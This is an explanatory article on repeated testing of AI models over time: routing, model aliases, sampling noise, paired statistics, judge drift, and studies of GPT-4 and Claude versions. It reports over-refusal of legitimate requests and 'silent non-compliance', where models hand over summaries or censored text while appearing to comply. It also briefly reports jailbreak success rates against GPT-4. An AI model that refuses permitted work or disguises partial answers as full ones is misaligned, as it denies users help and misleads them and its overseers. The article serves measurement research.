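# Repeated Testing of AI Models Over Time

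## What a repeated test is and what it can reveal

Repeated testing of an AI model means giving the same prompts to the model on two or more dates, or to two or more of its versions, and comparing the responses. The models are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which take in text (the prompt) and produce text in reply. Researchers and developers use repeated tests to find out whether a system now refuses requests it used to fulfil, and whether it has gained or lost an ability. Some of the changes they look for are unannounced. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) points out that a researcher cannot find out what a model would have answered last year to a question nobody asked it then.

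In an invented example, a chemistry teacher asks a chatbot in March which household cleaners give off poisonous gas when mixed, because she is making a safety poster. The chatbot gives her a table of six combinations. By June she has lost the table, so she pastes the same sentence into the same app and gets two lines declining to help with hazardous gases. She concludes that the company has tightened its rules.

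She may be right, but many other things could have changed between the two dates. The company could have put another model behind the same name, rewritten the standing instructions that the app sends with every message, or added a program that screens messages for dangerous chemistry. The app could have passed her June message to a more cautious model than usual. She may have changed to a cheaper plan, switched on web search, or asked her question at the end of a conversation about something grimmer. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to read a request in the light of earlier messages, so it can refuse a question that is harmless on its own if those messages showed signs of bad intent. Many apps also store facts about a user and feed them into later conversations. Possibly nothing changed, because models choose their words partly at random, and she might have got a refusal in March too if she had tried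 again.

### From prompt to answer

The model is only one of several pieces of software between the teacher's question and the reply. In outline, and with variations from one company to the next:

1. The prompt comes in by an *access path*: a chat app, a third-party cloud, or the developer's API (application programming interface), through which other software sends prompts to a model.
2. The app or the developer puts a *system prompt* in front of it, a set of instructions that the user did not write. The app may add stored facts about the user, earlier messages and search results.
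3. An input *filter*, a program separate from the model, checks the text and can block it.
4. A router picks the model that will handle the request and the server on which that model runs.
5. The model computes from its *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, how likely each possible next word is.
6. Sampling software draws one word from those candidates, adds it to the text and hands the text back to the model for the next word. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are often fragments of words.)
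7. An output filter checks the answer, as it appears or once it is complete, and can cut it off or replace it.

Someone who runs a model on her own computer has to deal only with steps 5 and 6 and anything she adds herself, while everyone else depends on what the provider shows.

A teacher who repeats a test in a chat app can control her wording and start a fresh conversation, but she usually can't see the system prompt, so the test reveals little. Anthropic's *System prompts* is unusual in disclosing these instructions, but it gives only one version for the company's current models, which Anthropic uses in some chats with web search turned off. Anthropic revises the instructions periodically, and the revisions do not apply to its API. A developer who uses the API writes her own system prompt or leaves it out, and can keep it identical for as long as she likes.

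Routing is harder to detect. In *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, OpenAI describes the default model as "a single auto-switching system" that combines several models, so one name in the app covered more than one set of weights. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced a test of safety routing in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). When a conversation touches on sensitive or emotional topics, the system may send a single message to a different model and then switch back. ChatGPT names the active model when a user asks, and The Decoder reported that the switch becomes obvious only then. When GPT-5 was current, hovering over the "Regenerate" button also showed which model had written the answer, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. According to OpenAI's help page for the later GPT-6 Sol, ChatGPT "can still switch automatically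 for safety".

API users get more information about which model answered. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes an optional setting that sends requests declined by a safety filter to a second model. The response includes the name of the model that produced it. For about an hour afterwards, requests in the same conversation that use the setting normally go straight to the second model, without first trying the one the developer requested. A tester who saves only the text of the answers will credit some of them to the wrong model.

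The API response can also show which layer stopped a request. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes three cases. If the input fails a validation check, the user gets an error code. If a filter stops the answer while it is streaming, the response counts as successful but carries a "refusal" label in a separate field. If the model declines, the refusal arrives as ordinary text with no label. A script that counts only errors therefore misses both filter stops and the model's own refusals, and searching the text for apologies can miss the filter stops.

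A test through the API therefore does not necessarily test the app. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, describes its app in its *Change Log* as a combination of model, web search, file reading, voice and safety functions. In November 2026 it began to offer most of these to API customers as switches. One switch turns on a safety check of prompts and answers, and a developer who tests with it off is testing a different system from the one the app's users get.

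### Fixed names and moving names

To repeat a test on the same model, a tester needs a name that keeps pointing to the same weights. A *pinned version* is a model name, often with a date in it, that the provider promises not to redirect. The provider makes no such promise about a general name, or alias. OpenAI said in 2023 that it offered both so that customers could stay on an old model, since a new one may improve on most measures but get worse at some tasks (quoted in the developer-forum post *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*).

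An alias can point to many different models over time. Between May 2024 and April 2026, DeepSeek put eleven models in turn behind the name "deepseek-chat", and in April it announced that the name would end in July. The successor name, "deepseek-v4-flash", also changed models. DeepSeek swapped in a retrained model at the end of July 2026, without changing the app, and from 10 September it temporarily routed the name to the next generation, V4.1 Flash. Anyone who tested "deepseek-v4-flash" in June, in August and in late September therefore tested three different models. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists "chat-latest", an alias designed to change models, which OpenAI introduced in May 2026 and had repointed three times by early October.

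A model's name doesn't reliably show whether the model behind it can change. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* calls it a common misconception that the company's newer, dateless names switch to the latest model. The name "claude-sonnet-4-6" is pinned, but the similar "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the newest dated release of that version. Names in chat apps are even less reliable. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* used the phrase "the new GPT‑5.6 Sol" for an update that kept the old name.

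Pinning a model version fixes only part of the system. Anthropic guarantees that the weights and configuration behind a model name stay the same, but warns that the router, safety filters and sampling software around them can change, with occasional minor effects on behaviour. It tells customers that such a change is the most likely cause if a stable model starts to behave differently. The effects need not be minor. In September 2026 OpenAI fixed an image-encoding fault in its software that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding pictures. The model names stayed the same, and OpenAI advised customers who use images to rerun their tests.

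### Temperature

In step 6 the software draws each word by lot, and *temperature* is the setting that decides how evenly the lots fall. The model gives every candidate word $i$ a score $z_i$. The software turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Suppose the reply to the teacher can begin in only two ways, with a word that leads into the table or with a word that leads into an apology, and the apology scores one point lower. At $T=1$ the apology comes up in about 27 runs out of 100. At $T=0.5$ it comes up in about 12, and as $T$ approaches zero it practically disappears. An unchanged system with these scores, at $T=1$, would quite often answer in March and refuse in June.

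A tester using the API can often set a constant temperature, but OpenAI does not accept a custom temperature for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model when it was released in September 2026. A low temperature also hides the apology that ordinary users would sometimes see at a higher one. The other remedy is to run each prompt many times, but the tester then has to decide how many runs are enough.

### Two designs

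Repeated tests come in two designs, and they answer different questions.

In a *version comparison*, the tester gives the same prompts to several versions of a model at about the same date, say to Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 in one week. She also uses the same access path, the same *judge* and, where the versions allow it, the same settings. The judge is the person, word list or model that labels each answer as refused or answered. The versions may differ in their filters as well as their weights; Anthropic, for example, sets its safeguards for each model individually. A version comparison shows in which direction a developer's models have moved from one release to the next. It can't show whether a service changed between releases, and it works only while the old versions still run. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the dates on which the company will shut down older models, after which nobody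 outside the company can test them.

In *monitoring*, the tester gives the same prompts to one named service on successive dates. The name, prompts, access path, user's settings and judge stay constant, while the provider can change anything behind the name, including the filters, routing, sampling, the app's system prompt and, if the name is an alias, the weights. If the service searches the web, the web content can change too. Monitoring can detect an unannounced change and date it to between the last run before it and the first run after it, but can't by itself identify which layer changed. The tester also has to start before the change happens, and she can't go back and test a week she skipped.

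The teacher unintentionally carried out monitoring with one prompt on two dates. For a version comparison, she would have sent the question in June to both the current model and its predecessor, if the company still offered it.

### What a one-off test misses

A *one-off test* is a measurement made only once. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, note that this is still the most common way for outsiders to audit AI systems, even though researchers have long acknowledged the value of repeating audits. A one-off test can establish that a model refused 20 of 200 prompts on a day in March, but not whether that was more or fewer than in January. A figure from someone else's January test helps little unless that tester used the same prompts, access path and judge.

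Two measurements can mislead as well, if the tester keeps only the totals. Suppose the model refuses 20 of the 200 prompts in March and again 20 in June. The refusal rate is 10 per cent both times. Prompt by prompt, the picture could be this:

| | Answered in June | Refused in June |
|---|---|---|
| **Answered in March** | 170 | 10 |
| **Refused in March** | 10 | 10 |

The model refused only ten prompts on both dates. It refused another ten only in March, and a different ten only in the later run. Testers call a prompt whose label differs between two runs a *discordant pair*, and there are 20 here even though the total number of refusals did not change. Some or all of these differences could be due to chance. The provider may also have loosened its treatment of medical questions and tightened its treatment of chemistry, which would matter a great deal to the teacher but not change the average.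 Similarly, in tests of ability, a model can keep its score on an exam while solving a different set of problems. A tester who hopes to repeat a test later therefore has to store every prompt and every answer along with the score.

### Will not, cannot, and neither of the two

A *refusal* is an answer that openly declines all or part of a request. Refusing a legitimate request, such as the teacher's, is *over-refusal*. Incapacity means that the model attempts the task and fails, for example because it cannot do the arithmetic or lacks knowledge of the event. To measure refusals, a judge only has to decide whether the model declined, but a test of ability needs a correct answer for comparison. Each can also distort the measurement of the other. A model that refuses 10 of 100 questions on a chemistry exam can score at most 90, however much chemistry it has learned. If a later version refuses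 none, its score may rise without any gain in ability.

A model's own explanation for declining a task is weak evidence of whether it is unable or unwilling to do it. Dai and colleagues asked models to repeat Wikipedia articles word for word, and some declined, saying the text was too long, which sounds like inability. The researchers then cut the article to 19,000 characters and asked again. If the model still gave length as its reason, they counted the reply as a refusal.

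In *silent non-compliance*, the model fails to do what the user asked while appearing either to comply or to be unable to. Dai and colleagues call such replies "non-explicit refusals" and describe several forms: a summary in place of the full text, a version with the sensitive passages removed, and a text that breaks off partway with an offer to continue. They exclude these replies from their refusal rate and analyse them separately. They can find such gaps fairly easily because they can compare each reply with the original article. Most requests have no original to compare with, and an incomplete answer may just as well result from the model's limited ability.

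This matters more for a repeated test than for a single test. If a developer trains a model to give partial answers where it used to decline openly, the refusal count falls even though users get little more help than before. An earlier answer helps because it shows what the system could once produce, although a new set of weights may really have lost the ability. If the teacher's June reply had been a tidy table of four combinations that left out the two most dangerous, she would have needed the March table to notice.

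## How many runs it takes to tell a change from chance

The chemistry teacher got an answer in March and a refusal in June. With the two scores from the temperature example, at $T=1$, an unchanged model would refuse her 27 times in 100, so it would answer first and then refuse about one time in five (0.73 × 0.27).

It helps to think of a prompt as having a refusal probability $p$ and of each run as one draw. Two single runs get different labels with probability

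$$2p(1-p)$$

because the model can refuse first and then answer, or the other way round. If the model refuses a prompt half the time, two single runs disagree half the time with no change in the system. At $p=0.02$ they disagree in about 4 per cent of cases.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models under 20 settings, which combined four temperatures with five seeds (the numbers that start the random draws). A judge model labelled every answer as refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of the requests got more than one label across the 20 settings. In an exploratory breakdown by keyword, requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, and requests about self-harm the most stable.

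Larsen also checked how often a single run matches the majority label. For Llama 3.1 8B, it did so 98.7 per cent of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3 per cent at temperature 1, where three runs reached 94.8 per cent. These figures slightly overstate how reliable a single run is, because it is one of the five runs that determine the majority. They also don't measure change, since the majority label stays the same if a model goes from refusing a prompt three times in five to refusing it every time. Larsen tested no model above 12 billion parameters, so the large commercial models may vary more or less.

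### Why temperature zero is not enough

Even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the word with the highest score, the same prompt often produces different text from run to run. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the variation to rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the result. It calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

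The model computes its scores with very long sums. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the software may split up the sums differently depending on the batch's size. That size depends on how busy the server is, so the last digits of the teacher's scores can depend on how many other people are using the service. If two words are nearly tied, that is enough to change which one wins, and everything after that point can change too.

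A server would return the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests, but a user can't control what everyone else sends. Differing answers are also commonly attributed to the chip's parallel processors, which may finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines rejects this as the main cause, because a graphics chip gives exactly the same result every time it repeats the same matrix multiplication.

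Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a software vendor's summary of the Thinking Machines experiment, reports that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs. All the outputs matched after the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) cites a slowdown of 61.5 per cent for the Thinking Machines version and reports an average of 34.35 per cent for LMSYS's own. People who run an open model on their own hardware can choose to accept the slowdown, but customers of a commercial service are limited to what the provider offers.

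The effect of batching is erratic. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a trial that ran one prompt on the open model Qwen3-8B, alone and in four different batches. In a batch of eight copies, the text diverged from the run-alone version at token 58, but in batches of 32 and 128 copies it matched that version exactly. Hardware also matters. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size at temperature zero and found that outputs differed, though rarely with more precise 32-bit arithmetic. A provider could therefore change some answers just by moving a model to other chips.

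Differences in wording between runs usually don't change a response's label. In Larsen's test of Qwen 2.5 7B at temperature zero, all five responses were identical for 18 per cent of the prompts, but the label varied for only 9 per cent.

Lowering the temperature to reduce noise also changes the behaviour under study, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against it for that reason. Suppose the choice between answering and refusing depends on the first word alone. A prompt refused 60 per cent of the time at the model's normal temperature would always be refused at zero, and one refused 40 per cent of the time would always be answered. A rise in the refusal rate from 10 to 45 per cent would then be invisible, while a rise from 49 to 51 per cent would look like a complete reversal.

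### Comparing two refusal rates

The alternative is to keep the normal temperature and run enough prompts. To work out how many, a tester first picks the two refusal rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$, that she wants to be able to tell apart. She also decides how often she will put up with a false alarm, conventionally 5 per cent, and how often she wants to catch a real change of that size, conventionally 80 per cent (the *power* of the test). The number of independent runs at each date is then

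$$n=\frac{\left(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+z_{\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the two rates. For a two-sided test, one that looks for rises and falls alike, $z_{\alpha/2}=1.96$ and $z_\beta=0.84$ with these conventions. The first square root measures the scatter to expect if nothing changed, and the second the scatter to expect if the change is real.

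| Change in refusal rate | Runs needed at each date |
|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 1,141 |
| 10% to 15% | 686 |
| 10% to 20% | 199 |
| 10% to 40% | 32 |

Small changes take many runs to detect because the formula divides by the square of the difference. The top row is realistic for harmless material, since the chat models that Dai and colleagues monitored refused between 1.2 and 3.9 per cent of the Wikipedia texts.

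The runs can be independent in two ways. The tester can send one prompt 199 times in fresh conversations on each date, in which case the result applies only to that prompt. Or she can draw 199 prompts at random from a large pool on each date and run each one once, in which case the result applies to the pool.

### The same prompts on both dates

A repeated test normally reuses its prompts, so the tester can compare results prompt by prompt. Suppose she runs 200 prompts once on each of two dates. On the second date, the model refuses 12 prompts it had answered before and answers 4 it had refused. The refusal rate has risen by 4 percentage points, and the result has changed for 16 prompts.

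*McNemar's test* uses only those 16 discordant pairs. If a prompt's refusal probability is the same on both dates, "refused, then answered" has probability $p(1-p)$ and "answered, then refused" has probability $(1-p)p$, which is the same number. So whatever the value of $p$, a discordant pair in an unchanged system is as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The tester works out how often 16 fair tosses split 12 to 4 or more unevenly, in either direction:

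$$P=2\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{16}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{16}=\frac{5034}{65536}\approx 0.077$$

Chance alone would produce a split this lopsided about once in 13 times, so the result misses the usual 5 per cent threshold. With one run each, 200 prompts were too few to tell whether the system had changed.

The same 4-point rise can be much stronger evidence. If 8 prompts had gone from answered to refused and none the other way, $P$ would be 0.008. If 20 had gone one way and 12 the other, the rate would still have risen by 4 points, but $P$ would be 0.22. With fewer than six discordant pairs, the test can't reach significance at the 5 per cent level, since even a split of 5 to 0 gives 0.0625. In a category of ten prompts, two new refusals raise the rate by 20 points but are very weak evidence of a change.

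Pairing greatly reduces the number of prompts needed to detect a change. If the 200 prompts produced 20 refusals in March and 28 in June, comparing only those totals as two separate samples would give a $P$ of about 0.22, whereas the paired test gives 0.077. Miller recommends the paired analysis wherever two models have answered the same questions. By his sample-size formula, a tester would need about 385 prompts to detect this 4-point rise with 80 per cent power if 8 per cent of labels change, as they did here. With a separate set of prompts on each date, she would need about 1,035 per date.

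His formula for the 95 per cent interval gives a rise of between 0.1 and 7.9 points in the 12-to-4 example. That just excludes zero, so the change counts as significant by this method but not by the exact test. The interval relies on an approximation that is rough with 16 discordant pairs, and I would not rely much on either result.

 

McNemar's test detects only a net shift in one direction, so it misses changes that cancel out. In the March and June table of the previous section, ten prompts went each way, and $P$ is 1. To judge whether those 20 discordant pairs reflect a real change, the tester can run the whole set twice on the same day and count how many prompts differ. If about 20 do, the difference between March and June is within the system's normal variation. If only four do, the provider has probably made the system looser on some prompts and stricter on others.

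### Three or more versions

For three or more versions on the same prompts, *Cochran's Q* extends McNemar's test. Let $k$ be the number of versions, $G_j$ the number of prompts that version $j$ refuses, and $L_i$ the number of versions that refuse prompt $i$. Then

$$Q=\frac{(k-1)\left[k\sum_j G_j^2-\left(\sum_j G_j\right)^2\right]}{k\sum_i L_i-\sum_i L_i^2}$$

Prompts that every version refuses, or every version answers, add nothing to the denominator. If the versions' true refusal rates are equal, $Q$ roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom.

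Suppose a third version joins the example, so that the three versions refuse 20, 28 and 30 of the 200 prompts, and 23 prompts get mixed labels. The numerator is 336 and the denominator is 46, so $Q$ is 7.3 and $P$ is 0.026. The versions probably differ, but $Q$ doesn't identify which ones, so the tester returns to McNemar's test for each pair. Say the third version refuses 14 prompts that the first answered and answers 4 that the first refused. $P$ for that pair is 0.031, which rises to 0.09 when she multiplies it by three to correct for testing three pairs. She can say that refusal rates varied across the series, but not which release changed them.

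### Five runs of one prompt are not five prompts

If a tester runs 40 prompts five times each, the five answers to each prompt resemble each other, so the margin of error is larger than it would be for 200 independent answers. Suppose the model refuses 10 per cent of the time. The formula for 200 independent answers gives a margin of 4.2 points either way. But if the model always treats a given prompt the same way, the four extra runs add no information about how it treats prompts in general, and the margin is that of 40 answers, or 9.3 points.

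Statisticians call such a group of related answers a *cluster*. With $K$ runs per prompt and a correlation $\rho$ between answers to the same prompt, the variance is larger than the simple formula gives by a factor of

$$1+(K-1)\rho$$

Paraphrases and translations of one prompt form clusters too, as do several questions about one text. When Miller allowed for clusters in a reading test with many questions per passage, the standard error tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The choice of cluster also affects the width of the interval. In *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), the interval around a ratio of 21 ran from 15 to 30 with answers grouped by prompt and from 6 to 78 with answers grouped by model.

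The simplest remedy is to calculate each prompt's share of refusals on each date, subtract the earlier share from the later one, and analyse the 40 differences. Extra runs of each prompt still help. In an example of Miller's with 198 questions, going from one run per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Beyond that, more runs help little, and the tester needs more questions to detect smaller differences.

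All this assumes that she wants to generalise to other prompts of the same kind. If she only wants to know whether the service now responds differently to these 40 prompts, more runs of each will keep reducing the uncertainty.

### False alarms

Monitoring projects usually track many topics at once. Take 50 independent categories, each tested at the 5 per cent level, in a system that never changes. On average 2.5 of them will show a "significant" change in every round. The probability of at least one false alarm in a round is

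$$1-0.95^{50}\approx 0.92$$

and with a round every two weeks, a year brings about 65 false alarms. Somebody who looks through the charts afterwards can generally find a news event to go with each of them.

One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Each category's $P$ then has to reach 0.001 instead of 0.05, which limits the chance of any false alarm in a round to 5 per cent. But the tests become less sensitive, so the tester needs 434 runs per category at each date instead of 199 to detect a rise from 10 to 20 per cent with the same power. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks the $m$ results from the smallest $P$ to the largest, finds the last one whose $P$ is no more than its rank times $0.05/m$, and accepts that result and all those ranked before it. If the tests are independent, this keeps the expected share of false alarms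 among the accepted results to 5 per cent or less.

Another remedy is a confirmation run, in which the tester repeats the prompts that raised the alarm many times. Dai and colleagues reran four prompts 100 times each, two that GPT-4.1 had refused and, for comparison, two that it had not. If a confirmation run used entirely new data from both dates, about one false alarm in 20 would appear again. But a tester who is monitoring a model can't go back and collect new answers for March. If the March count was low by chance, June will look high in the confirmation run too. A tester can prepare for this by collecting two full sets of answers at every date, using one to raise alarms and the other to check them.

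She should also write down the categories, the test and the alarm threshold before she sees any results. Otherwise she can, perhaps without noticing, regroup the prompts or switch tests until a result crosses the threshold, and the 12-to-4 example shows that a small change of this kind can be enough.

### When the judge changes

Even a large, well-planned test can give a wrong result if the judge changes between dates. Suppose a model refuses exactly 10 per cent of prompts throughout. The judge catches 95 per cent of the refusals and mislabels 2 per cent of the answers as refusals, so the measured rate is 11.3 per cent. If the judge's provider then updates it and it mislabels 5 per cent of the answers, the measured rate rises to 14 per cent, although the model under test has not changed.

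In Larsen's data, two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled the same 35,005 answers with the same instructions. The Llama judge labelled 87.0 per cent of them refusals and the Claude judge 80.4 per cent. A tester who switched from the Llama judge to the Claude judge between March and June would have recorded a 6.6-point fall in the refusal rate on identical text. Much of the gap concerns partial answers, and it shrinks to 2.7 points if partial help counts as refusal. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) likewise reports that two judges agreed much more often on borderline answers when they had two labels instead of three.

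Larsen's judges agreed on 89.1 per cent of the answers, which sounds better than it is. Both called most answers refusals, so they would have agreed on about 71 per cent by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.891-0.712}{1-0.712}\approx 0.62$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

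Other recent checks found higher agreement with humans. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) compared two judge models with a human annotator on 1,540 answers and found a kappa above 0.89. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two automatic methods of detecting refusals with three human annotators. On answers where the humans agreed with each other, WildGuard, a model trained for this kind of classification, matched them 96.3 per cent of the time, and a list of refusal phrases matched them 90.0 per cent of the time. On the full set, WildGuard agreed with the majority of the annotators on 89.5 per cent of answers. Reliability may also depend on language. In *AfriGuard* (2026), which deals with African languages, human reviewers agreed with just over 87 per cent of a judge model's safety labels.

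A judge model can also give different labels to identical text. Larsen found 154 prompts to which Qwen 2.5 7B had given the same response five times. For nine of them, the Claude judge, running at a temperature of 1, didn't give all five copies the same label. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) describes the growing use of panels of judges from different companies, with a rule such as three votes out of five. A panel evens out the quirks of one judge, but in a repeated test all its members have to stay the same.

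Dai and colleagues identified refusals with a list of phrases for each model, which they built by reading the model's first round of answers. The lists caught every refusal in that round, but they could miss later ones because the models' style changes and the lists stay the same unless someone updates them. The phrases for GPT-4.1 include "I can't repeat" and "I cannot fulfill". If a later update led the model to write "I'd rather not reproduce this passage", the list would miss that refusal and the refusal rate would appear to fall.

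The tester can fix this by relabelling the stored answers from all dates with the same judge or list whenever either one changes. An open model on her own computer makes a good judge because no provider can update or retire it. She should remove the dates and shuffle the answers before labelling. An unchanged judge can still misread a new style of refusal more often than an old one, so someone also has to read a random sample of answers from each date and compare the judge's error rates between dates.

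## Comparing successive versions on identical prompts

In mid-2023 many ChatGPT users were convinced that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, had got worse since its release in March. For *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same prompts to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. On several tasks the June version of GPT-4 did far worse than the March version, which seemed to prove the users right.

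Despite its title, the paper is a version comparison. OpenAI offered both versions of each model at the same time through its API, so the testers could run them side by side. They set the temperature to 0.1 and sent no system prompt of their own. The revised edition covers eight tasks, and most of the argument has been about three of them:

| Task | Prompts | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
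|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite: correct | 1,000 | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Code: accepted as written | 50 | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| Code: accepted once other text is removed | 50 | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |
| Sensitive questions: answered | 100 | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |

The code problems came from the easy section of LeetCode, a site that runs submitted programs against tests. The sensitive questions were ones the models were not supposed to answer directly, and the authors labelled every reply by hand.

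### Why the prime-number result shrank

The first edition reported a much steeper fall on prime numbers, from 97.6 per cent correct to 2.4 per cent. In July, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. A model could therefore get full marks by always answering "prime", or none by always answering "composite", without doing any arithmetic.

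Narayanan and Kapoor gave the same March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes. GPT-4's March version called nearly all of them prime, and its June version called nearly all of them composite, so a test using only these numbers would have shown a large improvement. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were about equally bad at the task and were guessing, each tending to give one particular answer.

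Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, drawn at random from between 1,000 and 20,000. On this larger set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84 per cent in March to 51 per cent in June. The primes appear to be the same as before. In the revised results, the June version labelled 987 of the 1,000 numbers composite and correctly identified 12 of the 500 primes, which is again 2.4 per cent. If the March version also repeated its old score on the primes, it classified 488 of them correctly, along with about 352 of the composites, or 70 per cent.

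Checking the last digit could account for most of the 70 per cent, since about 67 per cent of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. A program that called those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84 per cent on the revised test, the same as GPT-4 in March. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with any factor below 30 to block this shortcut, which would explain why the March version did so badly on their composites and fairly well on the random ones.

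The two sides also disagree about the model's written working. Chen and colleagues inspected eight of the March answers and judged the logic mostly sound, with seven correct conclusions. One answer lists the primes to try and concludes that none divides 19,997. Narayanan and Kapoor object that GPT-4 doesn't carry out a single division, though they admit that the line between doing the check and pretending to do it is unclear. The last-digit calculation favours Narayanan and Kapoor's reading but can't settle the matter, since a model could reach 84 per cent in other ways.

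### A change of behaviour and a loss of capability

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that a model can have a capability without showing it in response to a particular prompt. A model gets its capabilities mainly from pre-training, when it spends months learning to predict text. Pre-training costs too much to repeat, so developers update the model through fine-tuning, a much cheaper round of training that shapes how it responds. An update should therefore change a model's behaviour a lot but its capabilities only a little.

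The prompt for the code task asked for the code only, but in June both models put a row of three backticks before and after it, which chat apps use to display text as code. LeetCode can't run the backticks, so it rejected correct programs. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, GPT-4 scored 70 per cent in June, up from 52 per cent in March. They had not done this in the first edition, which Narayanan and Kapoor criticised for counting an attempt to be helpful against the model.

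Even the improvement may not be statistically significant. It is a net gain of nine problems out of 50, which is significant by the paired test in the previous section only if no more than four problems went from solved to unsolved. Readers can count these, because the authors released all the prompts and responses.

Scoring rules also produced other large changes. When asked to answer yes or no in square brackets, GPT-4 complied 99.5 per cent of the time in March and 0.5 per cent in June. The June version used the brackets but capitalised the word inside them. On a set of questions that required several searches of Wikipedia, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2 to 37.8 per cent, at least partly because the March version had often put its answers in a form the surrounding software couldn't read.

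One task in the revised edition, counting "happy" numbers, gives stronger evidence of a decline. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. (13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1.) Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 500 short intervals and asked how many happy numbers each contained. It was right 83.6 per cent of the time in March and 35.2 per cent in June. The average reply shrank from 2,164 characters to 10 because the June version gave only a number, even though it had been told to reason step by step.

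When the prompt did not ask for steps, the March version scored only 27 per cent, so writing out its working evidently helped it reach the right answers. A user who relied on the prompt that asked for steps in March was worse off with the June version. The experiment doesn't show whether another prompt would have got the June version to write out its working again. Narayanan and Kapoor's reply of July 2023 doesn't cover this task, because the edition they read had only four tasks and this wasn't one of them.

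They were right that the paper contained no evidence of lost capability, but that doesn't show that nothing was lost. To show that, a tester would have to find prompts that restore the old performance. The backtick check did this for code, but nobody did it for the happy numbers. In an October 2023 summary, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote more generally that a score may reflect the wording of the prompt more than anything intrinsic to the model. They also accepted that this distinction is little help to someone whose software has just stopped working.

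The refusal results have held up better, because refusing is a behaviour that the study measured directly. GPT-4 answered 21 of the 100 sensitive questions in March and 5 in June. Even in the least favourable case, where the March version had refused all five of the questions that the June version answered, chance would produce a shift this large only about once in 400 times. GPT-3.5's rise from 2 answers to 8 may be noise, since $P$ lies between 0.03 and 0.11, depending on which questions changed.

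GPT-4 also became harder to trick. When a popular jailbreak prompt told it to play a chatbot without morals, it answered 78 of the 100 questions in March and 31 in June. Its refusals also got shorter and were often just an apology, instead of the paragraph of reasons the March version had given.

The change was larger still on opinion-poll questions. GPT-4 answered 97.6 per cent of 1,506 questions in March and 22.1 per cent in June. GPT-3.5 still answered nearly all of them in June but gave a different opinion on 27 per cent. Randomness can't explain most of that 27 per cent, because when each version of GPT-3.5 was run twice, its answers differed between runs on only 2.8 per cent of the questions (March) or 7.0 per cent (June). Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls such a comparison of a model with itself a null test. He reviews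 earlier studies of changes in deployed models and considers these two figures the closest thing to a null test in any of them. He also notes that none of those studies states how small a change it could have detected.

### Three versions of Claude Opus

RefusalBench, which Weidener and colleagues ran in May 2026, took more precautions. They fixed the prompts and the analysis before they tested anything, ran each prompt five times and compared the versions prompt by prompt. The benchmark has 141 requests for help with computational protein design, in 47 groups of three. Within a group the task stays the same while the protein changes:

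- The *benign* prompt concerns a human protein with no known biosecurity problem.
- The *borderline* prompt concerns a protein from a dangerous microbe, such as the tuberculosis bacterium.
- The *dual-use* prompt concerns a toxin or an organism under the strictest controls, where the same work might serve medicine or a weapon.

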